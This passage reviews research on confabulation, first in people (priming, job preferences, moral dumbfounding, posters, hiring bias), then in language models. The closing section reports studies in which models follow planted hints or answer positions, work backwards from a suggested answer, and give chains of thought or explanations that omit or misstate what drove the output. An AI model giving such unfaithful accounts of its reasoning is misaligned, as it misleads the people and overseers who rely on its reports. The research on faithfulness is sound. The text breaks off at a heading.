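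In one experiment, Adriaanse and colleagues flashed words for 23 milliseconds each while 125 female students did a word-recognition task. The students then tasted chocolates. Those who had seen words about enjoying food ate 34 grams on average, compared with 24 grams for the others. The experimenters told some of the students who had seen the food words that the words could have affected how much they ate. Everyone then read an article claiming that concentration makes people crave sugar, and rated how much concentration the word task had required. A dieter who could not explain why she had eaten so much could now blame the task. Adriaanse and colleagues expected only dieters who had seen the food words, and had not been told about their possible effect, to do this. They report that the results suggested confabulation.

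This somewhat supports the idea that people invent reasons because they feel a need for them. It doesn't show that the reasons made anyone feel competent or learn more, since Adriaanse and colleagues left later effects to future research. Their prediction also counts somewhat against Bortolotti's view. If dieters no longer need an excuse once they know about the words, a true explanation can meet the same need, even when it cites an influence they never noticed.

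Bortolotti's evidence for a later benefit includes Wells and Iyengar's research on job seekers, *Positive illusions of preference consistency* (2005). In the first of their two studies, 548 students at 11 American colleges listed up to ten features of their ideal job in the autumn, and Wells and Iyengar asked them to do so again in February and May. They measured how stable each student's preferences were by dividing the number of features that two lists shared by the total number of different features on them. A student who named five features each time, two of them the same, would score 2/8, or 0.25. The average score for the autumn and May lists was 0.26.

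Students also rated how much they agreed that their preferences had not changed. In May, these ratings were almost unrelated to how much the lists had changed (a correlation of 0.07). The table shows how the February and May ratings correlated with the students' situation in May.

| Situation in May | Belief in February that preferences were stable | Belief in May that preferences were stable |
|---|---|---|
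| Negative feelings about the search or new job | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Number of job offers | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Wells and Iyengar conclude that students who had an illusion of stable preferences felt better and went on to receive more offers. But for outcomes in May, their main analyses in this study used students' belief in May that their preferences had been stable. By then, a student who had found a good job may have decided that it was what she had always wanted. The same belief measured in February, when only 12% had accepted an offer, barely predicted how many offers a student would have by May. Only 56% of the original students answered the last survey, and whether they did was related to how bad they had felt in February. The belief may also have been less of an illusion than it seems, because someone who forgets to list "good salary"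 the second time may still want one.

Wells and Iyengar did not ask students to explain their choices, so their study provides no direct evidence about invented reasons. Nobody seems to have measured confabulation and a later epistemic benefit in the same people. Researchers could do so by extending the chocolate experiment. After the dieters rated the word task, the researchers could ask how much in control of their eating they felt, then offer them accurate feedback about what influences it. If Bortolotti is right, dieters who had blamed the task would feel more in control than those who had learned about the words, and would make more use of the feedback. If they felt more in control but ignored the feedback, the excuse would have improved their mood without helping them learn.

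## What explaining oneself does for relations with other people

People usually explain what they did because somebody has asked, though the dieters in the chocolate experiment could have made their excuse to themselves. The director who hired Tim has to explain her choice to her colleagues, and a husband who comes home late has to explain himself to his wife. Several theorists think that people explain themselves mainly for such listeners, and that an invented reason can therefore serve its purpose without being true. They disagree about whether that purpose is to persuade listeners, deceive them, make a commitment to them or keep them as partners.

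### Justifying a choice to a listener

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument. People use it to find reasons that will persuade others and to judge the reasons others give them. On this view, the director looks for a reason her colleagues will accept and stops when she finds one, instead of searching her memory for what moved her. Some commentators on Cushman's article similarly argue that rationalisations mostly protect a person's reputation and do little to improve her decisions.

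Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019), in *Confabulating Reasons*, applies this idea to confabulation. She thinks confabulators are mostly offering arguments to justify their attitudes, rather than telling a psychological story about themselves, whether by tracking causes or by reading their own minds as they would someone else's. When the director says that Tim had more experience, she is mainly claiming that he was the right person to hire.

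Causal theories of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described would produce the same answer, because most people believe that experience usually gets someone hired. The two accounts differ when the usual cause is unflattering. If the director snaps at a colleague before lunch, a causal theory would lead her to say that she was hungry, while looking for a justification would lead her to say that he had been careless. The justification account also predicts that she will give different reasons for the same choice to suit her listeners, stressing experience to a panel that values it and Tim's easy manner to one that values teamwork.

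### Believing one's own story

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers propose that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar has to keep two versions of events in mind, and she may give herself away by looking nervous or trying too hard to seem calm. Someone who believes her own story avoids these problems. On the justification account, the director only has to find a good argument. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, she should also come to believe it in private, especially when she has something to gain by convincing people.

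The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in a paper published in 2019. Participants did a difficult mental task, and half then learned they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. That half became more overconfident about their results, even in private. Raising some participants' confidence through imprecise feedback also made them more persuasive. Expecting an audience can therefore change what a person privately believes. But the participants were judging how well they had done, not explaining why they did something.

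Von Hippel and Trivers's theory also fits the director poorly. She doesn't suspect her bias, so she has nothing to hide and would sound sincere anyway. The theory would better suit a director who had learned about implicit bias and could lose her job if anyone suspected her of it. Murray and Finocchiaro distinguish self-deception from confabulation for other reasons. They argue that a confabulator must be confident of her claim while a self-deceived person need not be, and that people sometimes deceive themselves intentionally but never confabulate intentionally.

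### Reasons as commitments

Philosophers use "mindreading" for working out what someone thinks, and "mindshaping" for the ways people bring each other's thoughts and behaviour into line with shared expectations, as parents do when they teach a child what to think and how to act. In *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) argue that people also shape their own minds by saying what they think. A self-explanation should therefore be judged partly by whether the person goes on to live up to it.

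They take this idea from the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who holds that people earn the authority to speak for their own minds by meeting the expectations they create, not just by being sincere. In one of Strijbos and de Bruin's examples, Sarah concludes after a discussion that all races are equally intelligent, but an implicit association test suggests a bias to the contrary. To earn the authority to say what she believes, she would have to examine her behaviour and take practical steps, such as changing how she handles job applications.

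Strijbos and de Bruin also imagine a shopper who chooses stockings because of their position but says she liked the knit. (In their version, the pairs differ.) Afterwards she buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to her friends. Strijbos and de Bruin suggest that she has earned authority over her claim to prefer the knit, even though she was wrong about why she first chose the stockings. They also consider that she may have formed the preference during the study.

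Her later purchases are good evidence of what she likes now, but much weaker evidence of what she liked when she pointed to the stockings, and they can't change the fact that position determined that choice. She can come to prefer the knit because she said she did, but saying so can't make it the reason she chose that pair. Strijbos and de Bruin accept that the past still matters, and propose only that the future should matter too. They would also extend the term "confabulation" to people who claim a belief but cannot bring their behaviour into line with it. That would blur a useful distinction between being wrong about oneself and failing to follow through, because a smoker who sincerely resolves to stop and then fails may have been entirely right about what she wanted.

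### Predictable shoppers and resilient marriages

Murray and Finocchiaro's pasta shopper invents a reason because it is in her interest to seem predictable. In their commentary describing the man afraid of the river, Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka similarly suggest that rationalisation is useful mainly because it makes people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners in joint projects.

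Murray and Finocchiaro add that shared projects also need resilience, because most stop being rewarding at some point. Their main example is marriage. They cite studies in which people rated their partners as more attractive than others did, and reported being more in love when they idealised their partners. In another study, people put their own chance of divorce at 22.6% on average, and the most common answer was zero. Murray and Finocchiaro put the real figure at between 40% and 60%. They think an accurate estimate would be less likely to help a couple get through hard times.

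Some of this optimism may be reasonable. A couple who have been happy together for ten years have good reason to expect to do better than the average newlywed couple, though nobody has grounds for an estimate of zero. The link between idealising and love also does not show which causes the other, since being in love probably leads people to idealise their partners. Overestimating a husband's looks is confabulation only in the wider sense of making an ill-grounded claim, because it is not an explanation of why someone married him.

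Murray and Finocchiaro hold that confabulators are wilfully ignorant. In their view, a confabulator makes a claim that neglects much of what she knows. She would not make the claim if she called the rest to mind, but she fails to recall it because that would threaten something she cares about. Her commitments make some thoughts hard to entertain, without her deciding to ignore them, just as a loyal sister would never consider betraying her brother for a small sum. As evidence, they cite a study by Solomon and Vazire in which people overrated their partners' looks but could accurately report how attractive others found their partners.

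But a woman who finds her husband beautiful and knows that others don't may simply have different taste and not be ignoring anything. A definition that requires wilful ignorance also fits standard cases of confabulation badly. Nothing the director knew would have revealed her bias, and the definition would exclude the split-brain patient P.S., who could not ignore a snow scene that the speaking half of his brain had apparently never received.

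### A parent who keeps working late

The commitment and predictability accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same conversation. Strijbos and de Bruin describe a parent who sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working long hours. Suppose his wife asks why he missed dinner again. He says that a client needed something urgently, and that she and the children come first. In fact, he finds it hard to leave while his colleagues are still at their desks, but he hasn't realized this.

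On the commitment account, he has given his wife the right to expect him home whenever there is no emergency. He can meet this expectation by moving his late meetings or agreeing to collect the children at six, so that seeing his colleagues no longer determines when he leaves. It will then be true that his family comes first, although no client kept him at work that evening. If he only repeats his answer, however sincerely, his wife will eventually stop listening. This happens in Strijbos and de Bruin's version, where the spouse wants him to look into what keeps him at work and do something about it.

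On Murray and Finocchiaro's account, the same answer would be valuable because it helps keep the couple together. It presents the missed dinner as an exception in the life of a devoted husband, so his wife thinks she knows what to expect from him, and both of them find a bad month easier to bear. The answer is most effective if neither of them keeps track of the late evenings.

But an explanation can make someone seem more predictable than he is. Suppose he is late four evenings out of five. If his wife believes his answer and expects him home on time every evening, she will be wrong four times a week. If he had told her that he nearly always stays late, she would be wrong only once. Murray and Finocchiaro could reply that the answer still makes the marriage more resilient. It may do so for a while, but it also hides a problem the couple could have dealt with.

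If his evenings never change, his answer has failed as a commitment but may still have helped preserve the marriage. Either way, he might have done as well without inventing anything. Saying "I don't know why I keep staying, but I'll be home by six this week" would commit him at least as firmly, and his wife could check it more easily. A commitment can also bind someone to the wrong principle, as with Jefferson's woman who walks past beggars. If the husband had said that a good father puts earning first, he would have stayed at the office to be consistent.

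### Moral dumbfounding as a test of justification

If people judge first and look for reasons afterwards, they should keep their judgements even when someone rebuts their reasons. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy tested this in 2000 by interviewing 31 University of Virginia students about the story of the brother and sister who slept together once. The interviewer argued against each reason a student gave, mainly by pointing out that nobody in the story had come to harm. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of the students said at first that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and 32% said so at the end. The other 68% still disapproved, which Haidt took as evidence that moral judgements come from intuition.

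Royzman and colleagues objected that the students probably had a good reason, namely that they did not believe the story. They asked 24 other students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable its claims were. The students readily accepted that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but doubted that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

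The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. The interviewer told most of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from a list of possible harms fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the behaviour would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the story were harmless.

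In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as potentially dumbfounded only if they believed that nobody was harmed and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four still disapproved. After the researchers interviewed these four about their inconsistent answers, only one still counted as dumbfounded. They therefore put the rate at 1 in 53, which is not significantly different from zero.

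This figure may make dumbfounding look rarer than it is, because 39 of the 53 students could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they said. Of the 14 who could, 4 counted as dumbfounded before the final interviews and 1 did after them, but 14 people are too few for a reliable estimate. McHugh, McGann and colleagues add in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that the interviews put students under pressure to be consistent. Without the interviews, the count would have been 4 in 53, which is significantly above zero.

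McHugh and colleagues' main objection is that people who tick a reason on a questionnaire may not have based their judgement on it. They ran two studies with stricter criteria for excluding people. The first excluded participants only if they had both mentioned the reason in their own words and endorsed it. The second also tested whether participants applied reasons about harm consistently in other situations, which few did. The researchers found dumbfounding in both studies. Consistency is a demanding test, however, because someone may judge one case by the harm it causes and overlook harm in another.

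The measured rate depends heavily on what researchers count. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) interviewed people about four stories and challenged their answers. People admitted having no reason in 17% of cases and gave unsupported declarations, such as "it's just wrong", in 9%. In computer tasks that offered "no reason" as an option, 20% of students and 16% of online participants selected it. Including people who wrote an unsupported declaration raised these figures to 32% and 24%. So some people do seem to keep a judgement without having a reason for it, but probably far fewer than Haidt's 68%.

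A dumbfounded person admits that she has no reason, so she is not confabulating. The studies therefore show that people do not always invent a reason, even when someone presses them to justify themselves. Royzman and colleagues' interviews still offer some support for the justification account, because the students adapted what they said to their listener by dropping reasons that they still believed but that the interviewer had ruled out.

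Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when defending a judgement of someone's character than when defending a judgement of the harmless but offensive act itself. Some of Haidt's students may have had thoughts about the siblings' character that they had little chance to express in a discussion of harm.

Giving reasons also seems to take effort that judging does not. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a report by Haidt and Björklund that giving people a second mental task increased dumbfounding but left their judgements unchanged. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) describes a preregistered experiment on the same question. Haidt and Björklund's result fits the idea that people judge first and find reasons later, but it may also be that busy people fail to put into words reasons they already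 have.

### What would tell the accounts apart

All four accounts predict that people explain themselves differently when they have an audience, so comparing public with private explanations can't show which account is right. The accounts differ more in their predictions about what the person privately believes and what she does next.

| Account | What an audience should change | What should happen later |
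|---|---|---|
| Justification | People choose reasons that suit the listener | They avoid openly contradicting themselves |
| Self-deception | Private belief moves towards the story, especially when persuading pays | They act on the belief, even when nobody is watching |
| Commitment | The reason binds more firmly if the listener can check | Conduct moves towards the stated reason |
| Predictability and resilience | People make rosier claims about things they care about | The relationship or project lasts, whether or not the claim comes true |

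Murray and Finocchiaro propose an experiment with people who have just signed up for a marathon. Participants would estimate, publicly or anonymously, how likely they were to stick to their training. Murray and Finocchiaro predict that anonymity would have a small effect overall and a larger one on people who care more about the race. But anyone who wants to look determined would also give a higher estimate in public, as the justification account predicts. Some participants might give estimates they did not believe, so researchers would have to check their private beliefs, for example by paying them for accurate forecasts.

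In an earlier study by Vogel and colleagues, people accepted most of the switched faces even though they picked a reason on a screen instead of telling it to anyone. They therefore didn't need a listener in the room, but they knew that researchers would see their answers and may have been following a habit formed in conversation. In the political experiments in Lund, opinions changed even when people had only read out a false answer. This suggests that views can change without people committing themselves to a reason, but it leaves open whether people stick to a reason more closely in their later conduct when a partner can hold them to it.

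A version of the card trick could test this. After a switch, some participants would write down a reason and destroy the note, others would tell a stranger, and others would tell a partner who would watch their next choices. All would then choose between new pairs of faces. Suppose they had praised the woman's dark hair. If only those with a watching partner then chose dark-haired women, that would support the commitment account. If those who had told a stranger did so too, even when choosing in private, they would probably have come to believe their own story.

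Another group would give no reason for their first choice and only tell their partner what they planned to look for next. If they kept to that plan as well as the others kept to their reasons, people would not need invented reasons to commit themselves.

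## How giving reasons affects the quality of later decisions

A husband who blames a client for his late evening may satisfy his wife but decide no better the next night. Researchers test whether giving reasons improves decisions by asking some people to explain themselves and comparing their results with those of people who weren't asked. The effect varies greatly between tasks. Giving reasons seems to make people worse at choosing posters but better at learning biology, and in hiring it may let them discriminate without noticing.

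### Jams, courses and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who just gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who rated every attribute of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, and that rating every attribute made the courses look more alike.

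But disagreeing with experts about jam is harmless, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, had people judge their own choices. They showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, after being told that they would not have to hand in their answers. The others wrote about their studies and career plans.

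All the women then rated the posters and chose one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room. Another experimenter phoned them, usually two to six weeks later, and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. A satisfaction score of zero in the table is roughly the average for everyone who answered.

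| | Wrote about their studies | Wrote down their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the paintings (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took home a painting | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction | 0.26 | −0.26 |

### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Wilson and colleagues explain the results by how people weigh the attributes of what they are judging. Someone may like a Monet without knowing why. If she has to say why, she thinks of reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, perhaps that the colours are dull and that a haystack is not much of a subject. She then gives these points more weight than before, overlooks what had attracted her, and decides she likes the picture less. Once the poster she chose is on her wall, she no longer analyses it, so she goes back to her usual way of judging pictures and regrets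 her choice.

The women's written reasons fit this account. On average, the women gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), although the control group clearly preferred the paintings. The attitude their reasons implied also correlated very strongly with the ratings they gave next (0.93). That correlation alone does not show that the reasons changed anyone's mind, since people who already like a poster will also write nice things about it. Better evidence is that participants were randomly assigned to write reasons or not, and the two groups came to like different posters.

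The explanation for the regret has weaker support. When they chose, women who gave reasons liked their poster at least as much as the control group did, so their dissatisfaction developed later. But if they were dissatisfied because giving reasons had led them to the wrong poster, those who still chose a painting should have been as satisfied as the control group. Their satisfaction averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for women in the control group who chose a painting. The six who had chosen a humorous poster and could be reached by phone were the least satisfied, at −0.45. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such small groups, especially since the women's own choices determined which group they were in.

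People can know why they chose something and still have chosen badly. For example, a woman who took the cat poster home because she had just written that it was funny could have reported that reason correctly.

### When analysing reasons does no harm

Knowledge of a subject seems to protect people from the effects of giving reasons. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.6 on average, compared with 7.4 for those who gave none. Among women who had taken more courses, the averages were 6.5 and 6.3. The difference between the two levels of knowledge was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but an earlier experiment by Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn found the same pattern in political attitudes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs about a subject, so whichever belief comes to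 mind is likely to support what they already feel.

The effect should also disappear when the real reasons are obvious. A can opener has few plausible merits, and someone who lists them will probably include the ones that matter to her. Even a wrong reason is harmless if it favours the same choice as the feeling. Someone who wrongly thinks she likes a painting for its colours will still choose the painting she likes. People who concentrate on how they feel, without trying to explain it, do not change their attitudes in the same way.

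More analysis may not help, since Wilson and Kraft found that people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. But some changes of attitude are welcome, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that people might do well to disrupt feelings such as fear of public speaking and racial prejudice by examining their reasons for them.

Much of this evidence comes from Wilson's group, and the jam and poster studies were small. The course study was larger and found a similar effect, but the effect could vary a lot from one set of posters to another because it depends on what participants know and which reasons are easy to state. The studies support the claim that giving reasons *can* lead people to make worse choices, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary shopping.

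### Criteria that change to suit the candidate

When people choose between candidates, their preferences can change their reasons, the reverse of what happened in the poster study. In hiring experiments published in 2005, Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for jobs such as police chief, which many people associate with men. The applicants' gender did not affect how evaluators rated their toughness or communication skills, but evaluators considered a quality more important when the man was good at it.

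Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, report six studies of hiring and college admissions in which participants inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications. This made them appear unbiased, even to themselves. It happened with both race and gender, and whether people favoured their own group or another.

Some invented numbers show how the bias can escape notice. Suppose a man scores 8 out of 10 for experience and 5 for education, while a woman scores 5 and 8. An evaluator who gives experience a weight of 0.6 and education 0.4 will prefer the man:

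man: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

woman: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2

Now suppose the two applicants exchange CVs, and another evaluator gives education a weight of 0.6 and experience 0.4. The man again wins by 6.8 to 6.2. Each evaluator has read the CVs correctly and applied a reasonable standard. Each could report her weights perfectly, as many participants did in Morris and colleagues' study of homes. But each has made only one decision, and nobody can see the discrimination without comparing the two.

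A sincere reason can therefore hide discrimination better than a lie. A liar knows she is hiding something, but an evaluator who believes her own reason will find it sound when she checks it, and will feel more certain that she was fair. This fits Uhlmann and Cohen's finding that rationalising a hiring decision is linked to feeling objective. In 2007 they also reported that making people feel objective led them to rely more on stereotypes. If so, Roger's consistent view of himself, which counts towards the epistemic innocence of his explanation, would also make him more likely to reject another candidate like Katie.

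### A replication that reversed the bias

Those findings have not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues combined materials from the 2005 and 2007 studies in a much larger experiment. This time, male evaluators favoured the woman for police chief, especially if the researchers had made them feel objective. Participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to set criteria that suited the woman. Female evaluators showed some of the original bias against women, but this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Uhlmann helped run the replication, so a misunderstanding of the original method is unlikely to explain the different results.

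Attitudes may have changed in the 15 years between the studies, or the original result may have been a fluke of small samples. Tierney and colleagues also found that people who had taken part in similar studies, or who strongly rejected sexism, tended to favour women. They think some men were trying not to look sexist, which those men might not do when hiring for a real job. The replication is therefore a poor guide to how employers treat women, as are the original experiments.

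The difference between the two sets of studies is less of a problem for the idea that people adjust their criteria. In both sets, some participants appear to have set standards that suited the candidate they favoured, although the favoured candidate differed. Norton and colleagues likewise found that people who favoured members of another group adjusted their criteria. But the pattern went in opposite directions in two experiments, so it needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

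### Setting the criteria first

If people fit their criteria to a candidate, they should discriminate less when they have to choose the criteria before they know who the candidates are. Uhlmann and Cohen tested this in 2005 and found that evaluators who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender did not discriminate. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, so this result still rests on the original small sample.

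Better evidence comes from a 2019 study in which Charles Ebersole, a co-author of the replication, asked people to assess two studies comparing day care with care at home. One had assigned children to groups at random, and the other had used statistical matching. Tierney and colleagues report that participants who saw the results first gave a higher rating to whichever method supported what they already believed, while those who first said which method was more valid showed no such bias.

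Tierney and colleagues' reanalysis also suggests that people can shift their standards to fit what they believe, even when they don't want it to be true. Some parents believed that home care was better but used or expected to use day care, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. They still favoured the method that supported their belief. Similarly, an evaluator might shift her criteria to favour a man just because she expects him to do the job better, even if she would be glad to appoint a woman.

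Committing to criteria would not have stopped the director from believing that Tim had more experience than Arya, because her mistake was about the facts rather than the standard. It might have prompted a colleague to count the years, though. An employer can also choose criteria in advance that favour one group. And writing down criteria is itself a way of giving reasons, so the problem with the posters could return. A panel may give a lot of weight to years of experience because they are easy to name and count, and too little to a quality that good managers recognise but struggle to describe.

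### Explaining a text to oneself

Educational psychologists use "self-explanation" in a different sense, to mean explaining material to oneself while studying it. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to do this after each sentence of a passage about the circulatory system. Ten others read the passage twice. The students who explained the passage improved more between tests taken before and after studying it. Those who explained the most all ended up with a correct model of how blood circulates, while many of the other students did not. The experiment was small, but a 2018 meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues found that prompting people to explain what they were learning improved their learning by about half a standard deviation on average.

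These students also produced plausible explanations that could be wrong, but they could check them against the material. A student who thinks that blood goes from the heart to the body and straight back will be puzzled when she reads that it also passes through the lungs. Her explanation does not affect how the heart works, so she can compare the two. The women in the poster study had no comparable check, because explaining their preferences changed those preferences. An evaluator who adjusts her standard to fit a candidate has the same difficulty, since by her new standard she has chosen correctly.

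### When to ask for reasons

Together, the experiments suggest that the effect of giving reasons depends on whether a wrong reason will be discovered, whether people can easily put what matters into words, and who suffers if they are wrong.

| Task | Will a wrong reason come to light? | Can people say what matters? | Who suffers from a mistake? | Likely effect of giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
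| Learning from a text | Often, through later sentences or a test | Yes | The learner | Better understanding |
| Buying a can opener | Quickly, in use | Yes | The buyer | Little change |
| Buying a painting without knowing much about art | Perhaps, but only after the purchase | Hardly | The buyer | A worse choice |
| Hiring | Seldom | In part | Mostly the rejected applicant | Fairer if the criteria come first, but otherwise a cover for bias |

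Good feedback can improve later decisions even when people find it hard to identify their reasons. A buyer who regrets her choice of poster may learn to trust her first reaction next time, provided she realises that her list of reasons misled her. Without feedback, nothing corrects the weight people give to reasons that are easy to express, so those reasons affect later decisions more. A witness who justifies an altered statement gets almost no feedback, and the accused may suffer for her mistake.

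Hiring gives particularly misleading feedback. If Tim does well, the director will feel that she was right to value his experience, but she will never see how Arya would have done. Arya, who loses out, cannot see how the director weighed the two CVs. The director's feelings are also a poor standard for this choice, though someone buying a picture for her bedroom can reasonably go by what she likes. So it is reasonable to ask an employer for reasons, even if this makes her judgement a little cruder, and to ask for them before she sees any names. If the director recorded in advance how much experience would count for each job, a colleague could check after 20 appointments whether experience had counted for more whenever a man had more of it.

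## How well language models explain their own behaviour

Nobody can make the director choose between Tim and Arya afresh with the names swapped, so a colleague who wants to check her reasons has to wait for 20 appointments. A language model, the AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering earlier attempts. Researchers can therefore change one detail, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the reason the model gives. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches what caused the output. Confabulation has to be sincere, and it is unclear whether a language model can be sincere, so "unfaithful" is a safer term for a model's wrong explanations.

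### How a model comes to give a reason

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns them into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes these through many layers of calculation to get a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Suppose a user asks a model whether to hire Tim or Arya, and it answers "Tim". If the user asks why, the model runs again on a text that now includes its answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that this explanation is a separate computation, which is not guaranteed to use whatever produced the answer. The model may simply give the reasons people usually give for hiring someone like Tim. Gazzaniga's split-brain patient explained the shovel in much the same way, but the snow scene apparently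 never reached the speaking half of the patient's brain. A language model, by contrast, can still draw on the activations from the earlier text, although it may not.

A chain of thought is a series of steps that a model writes before it answers. The steps become part of the text, so they can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the written steps may not be the ones that led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 to work out the perimeter. The model doesn't mention the correction, so anyone who followed its written steps would get a different answer.

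A model can even explain an earlier choice that it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten options. Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, but the models' later answers were spread across all ten options. The models therefore could not have settled on a particular option beforehand. Once a model had named an option, it gave an explanation that supported it. When the researchers wrote a secret choice and a reason for it into the text in advance, the models could retrieve both.

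### Hints that change the answer but not the explanation

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often picked the option in that position, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. When the option in that position was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

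Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. The researchers added a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C". The models usually gave the suggested answer, often when they would have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

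*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many of these chains of thought are incomplete rather than false. Its evidence comes from asking three models each question 128 times. With one type of hint, the small model Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint at least once in 16 responses nearly 90% of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50%. This shows that a model that omits a hint may be able to mention it. But a model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses would reach about the same figure as Gemma, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Most users read only one response, so they would usually not learn about the hint.

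Eftekharizadeh tested the explanations that models gave after answering 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The questions included an added sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how much this sentence increased the share of answers that matched the expert's, and how often the models gave the expert as a reason in their explanations.

| Model | Increase in answers matching the expert's | Explanations that credited the expert |
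|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

These models are far smaller than those behind leading chatbots, and they had only 48 tokens to finish a sentence beginning "Because". The prompt may also have been a request to justify the option rather than to report what had influenced them. Bergamaschi Ganapini found the same ambiguity in human explanations. Still, citing the expert would have been a respectable justification, unlike citing the position of a pair of stockings, and the models hardly ever did so.

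The models might have used the expert's opinion in their explanations without naming it, so Eftekharizadeh examined their activations. The option the expert had named could be read from the activations almost perfectly, but editing the part that encoded it had no clear effect on one model's explanations. In the model with the largest effect, an edit based on scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert, had an effect 61% to 76% as large. Eftekharizadeh concludes that it remains unresolved whether the explanations draw on the expert's opinion. The experiment does show that finding a cause in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model's explanation used it.

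### Tracing an addition problem

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with a trace of its calculations. According to Barez and colleagues, some parts of the network worked like a lookup table, for example when adding a number near 36 to one near 60, while others calculated. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, without mentioning the lookup table.

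Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this answer, because anyone asked how people add would say the same. The model has presumably read many descriptions of the schoolbook method but none of the method it uses itself. The explanation would help someone predict that the model will get similar sums right, but it could mislead someone trying to predict its mistakes.

The researchers also gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote out a calculation that reached 4. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find the intermediate value it needed, 0.8. This resembles someone rationalising a conclusion she wants, whereas the addition answer looks more like ignorance of how the model did the sum.

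The tracing method also has a weakness because it relies on a substitute model, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers train the substitute to imitate the original but build it so that its parts are visible. They can check a trace by changing the original model. For example, a trace suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Such checks make a trace better evidence than the model's own account, but they take a lot of work for each question.

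### Six models and a seventeen-year-old's answer

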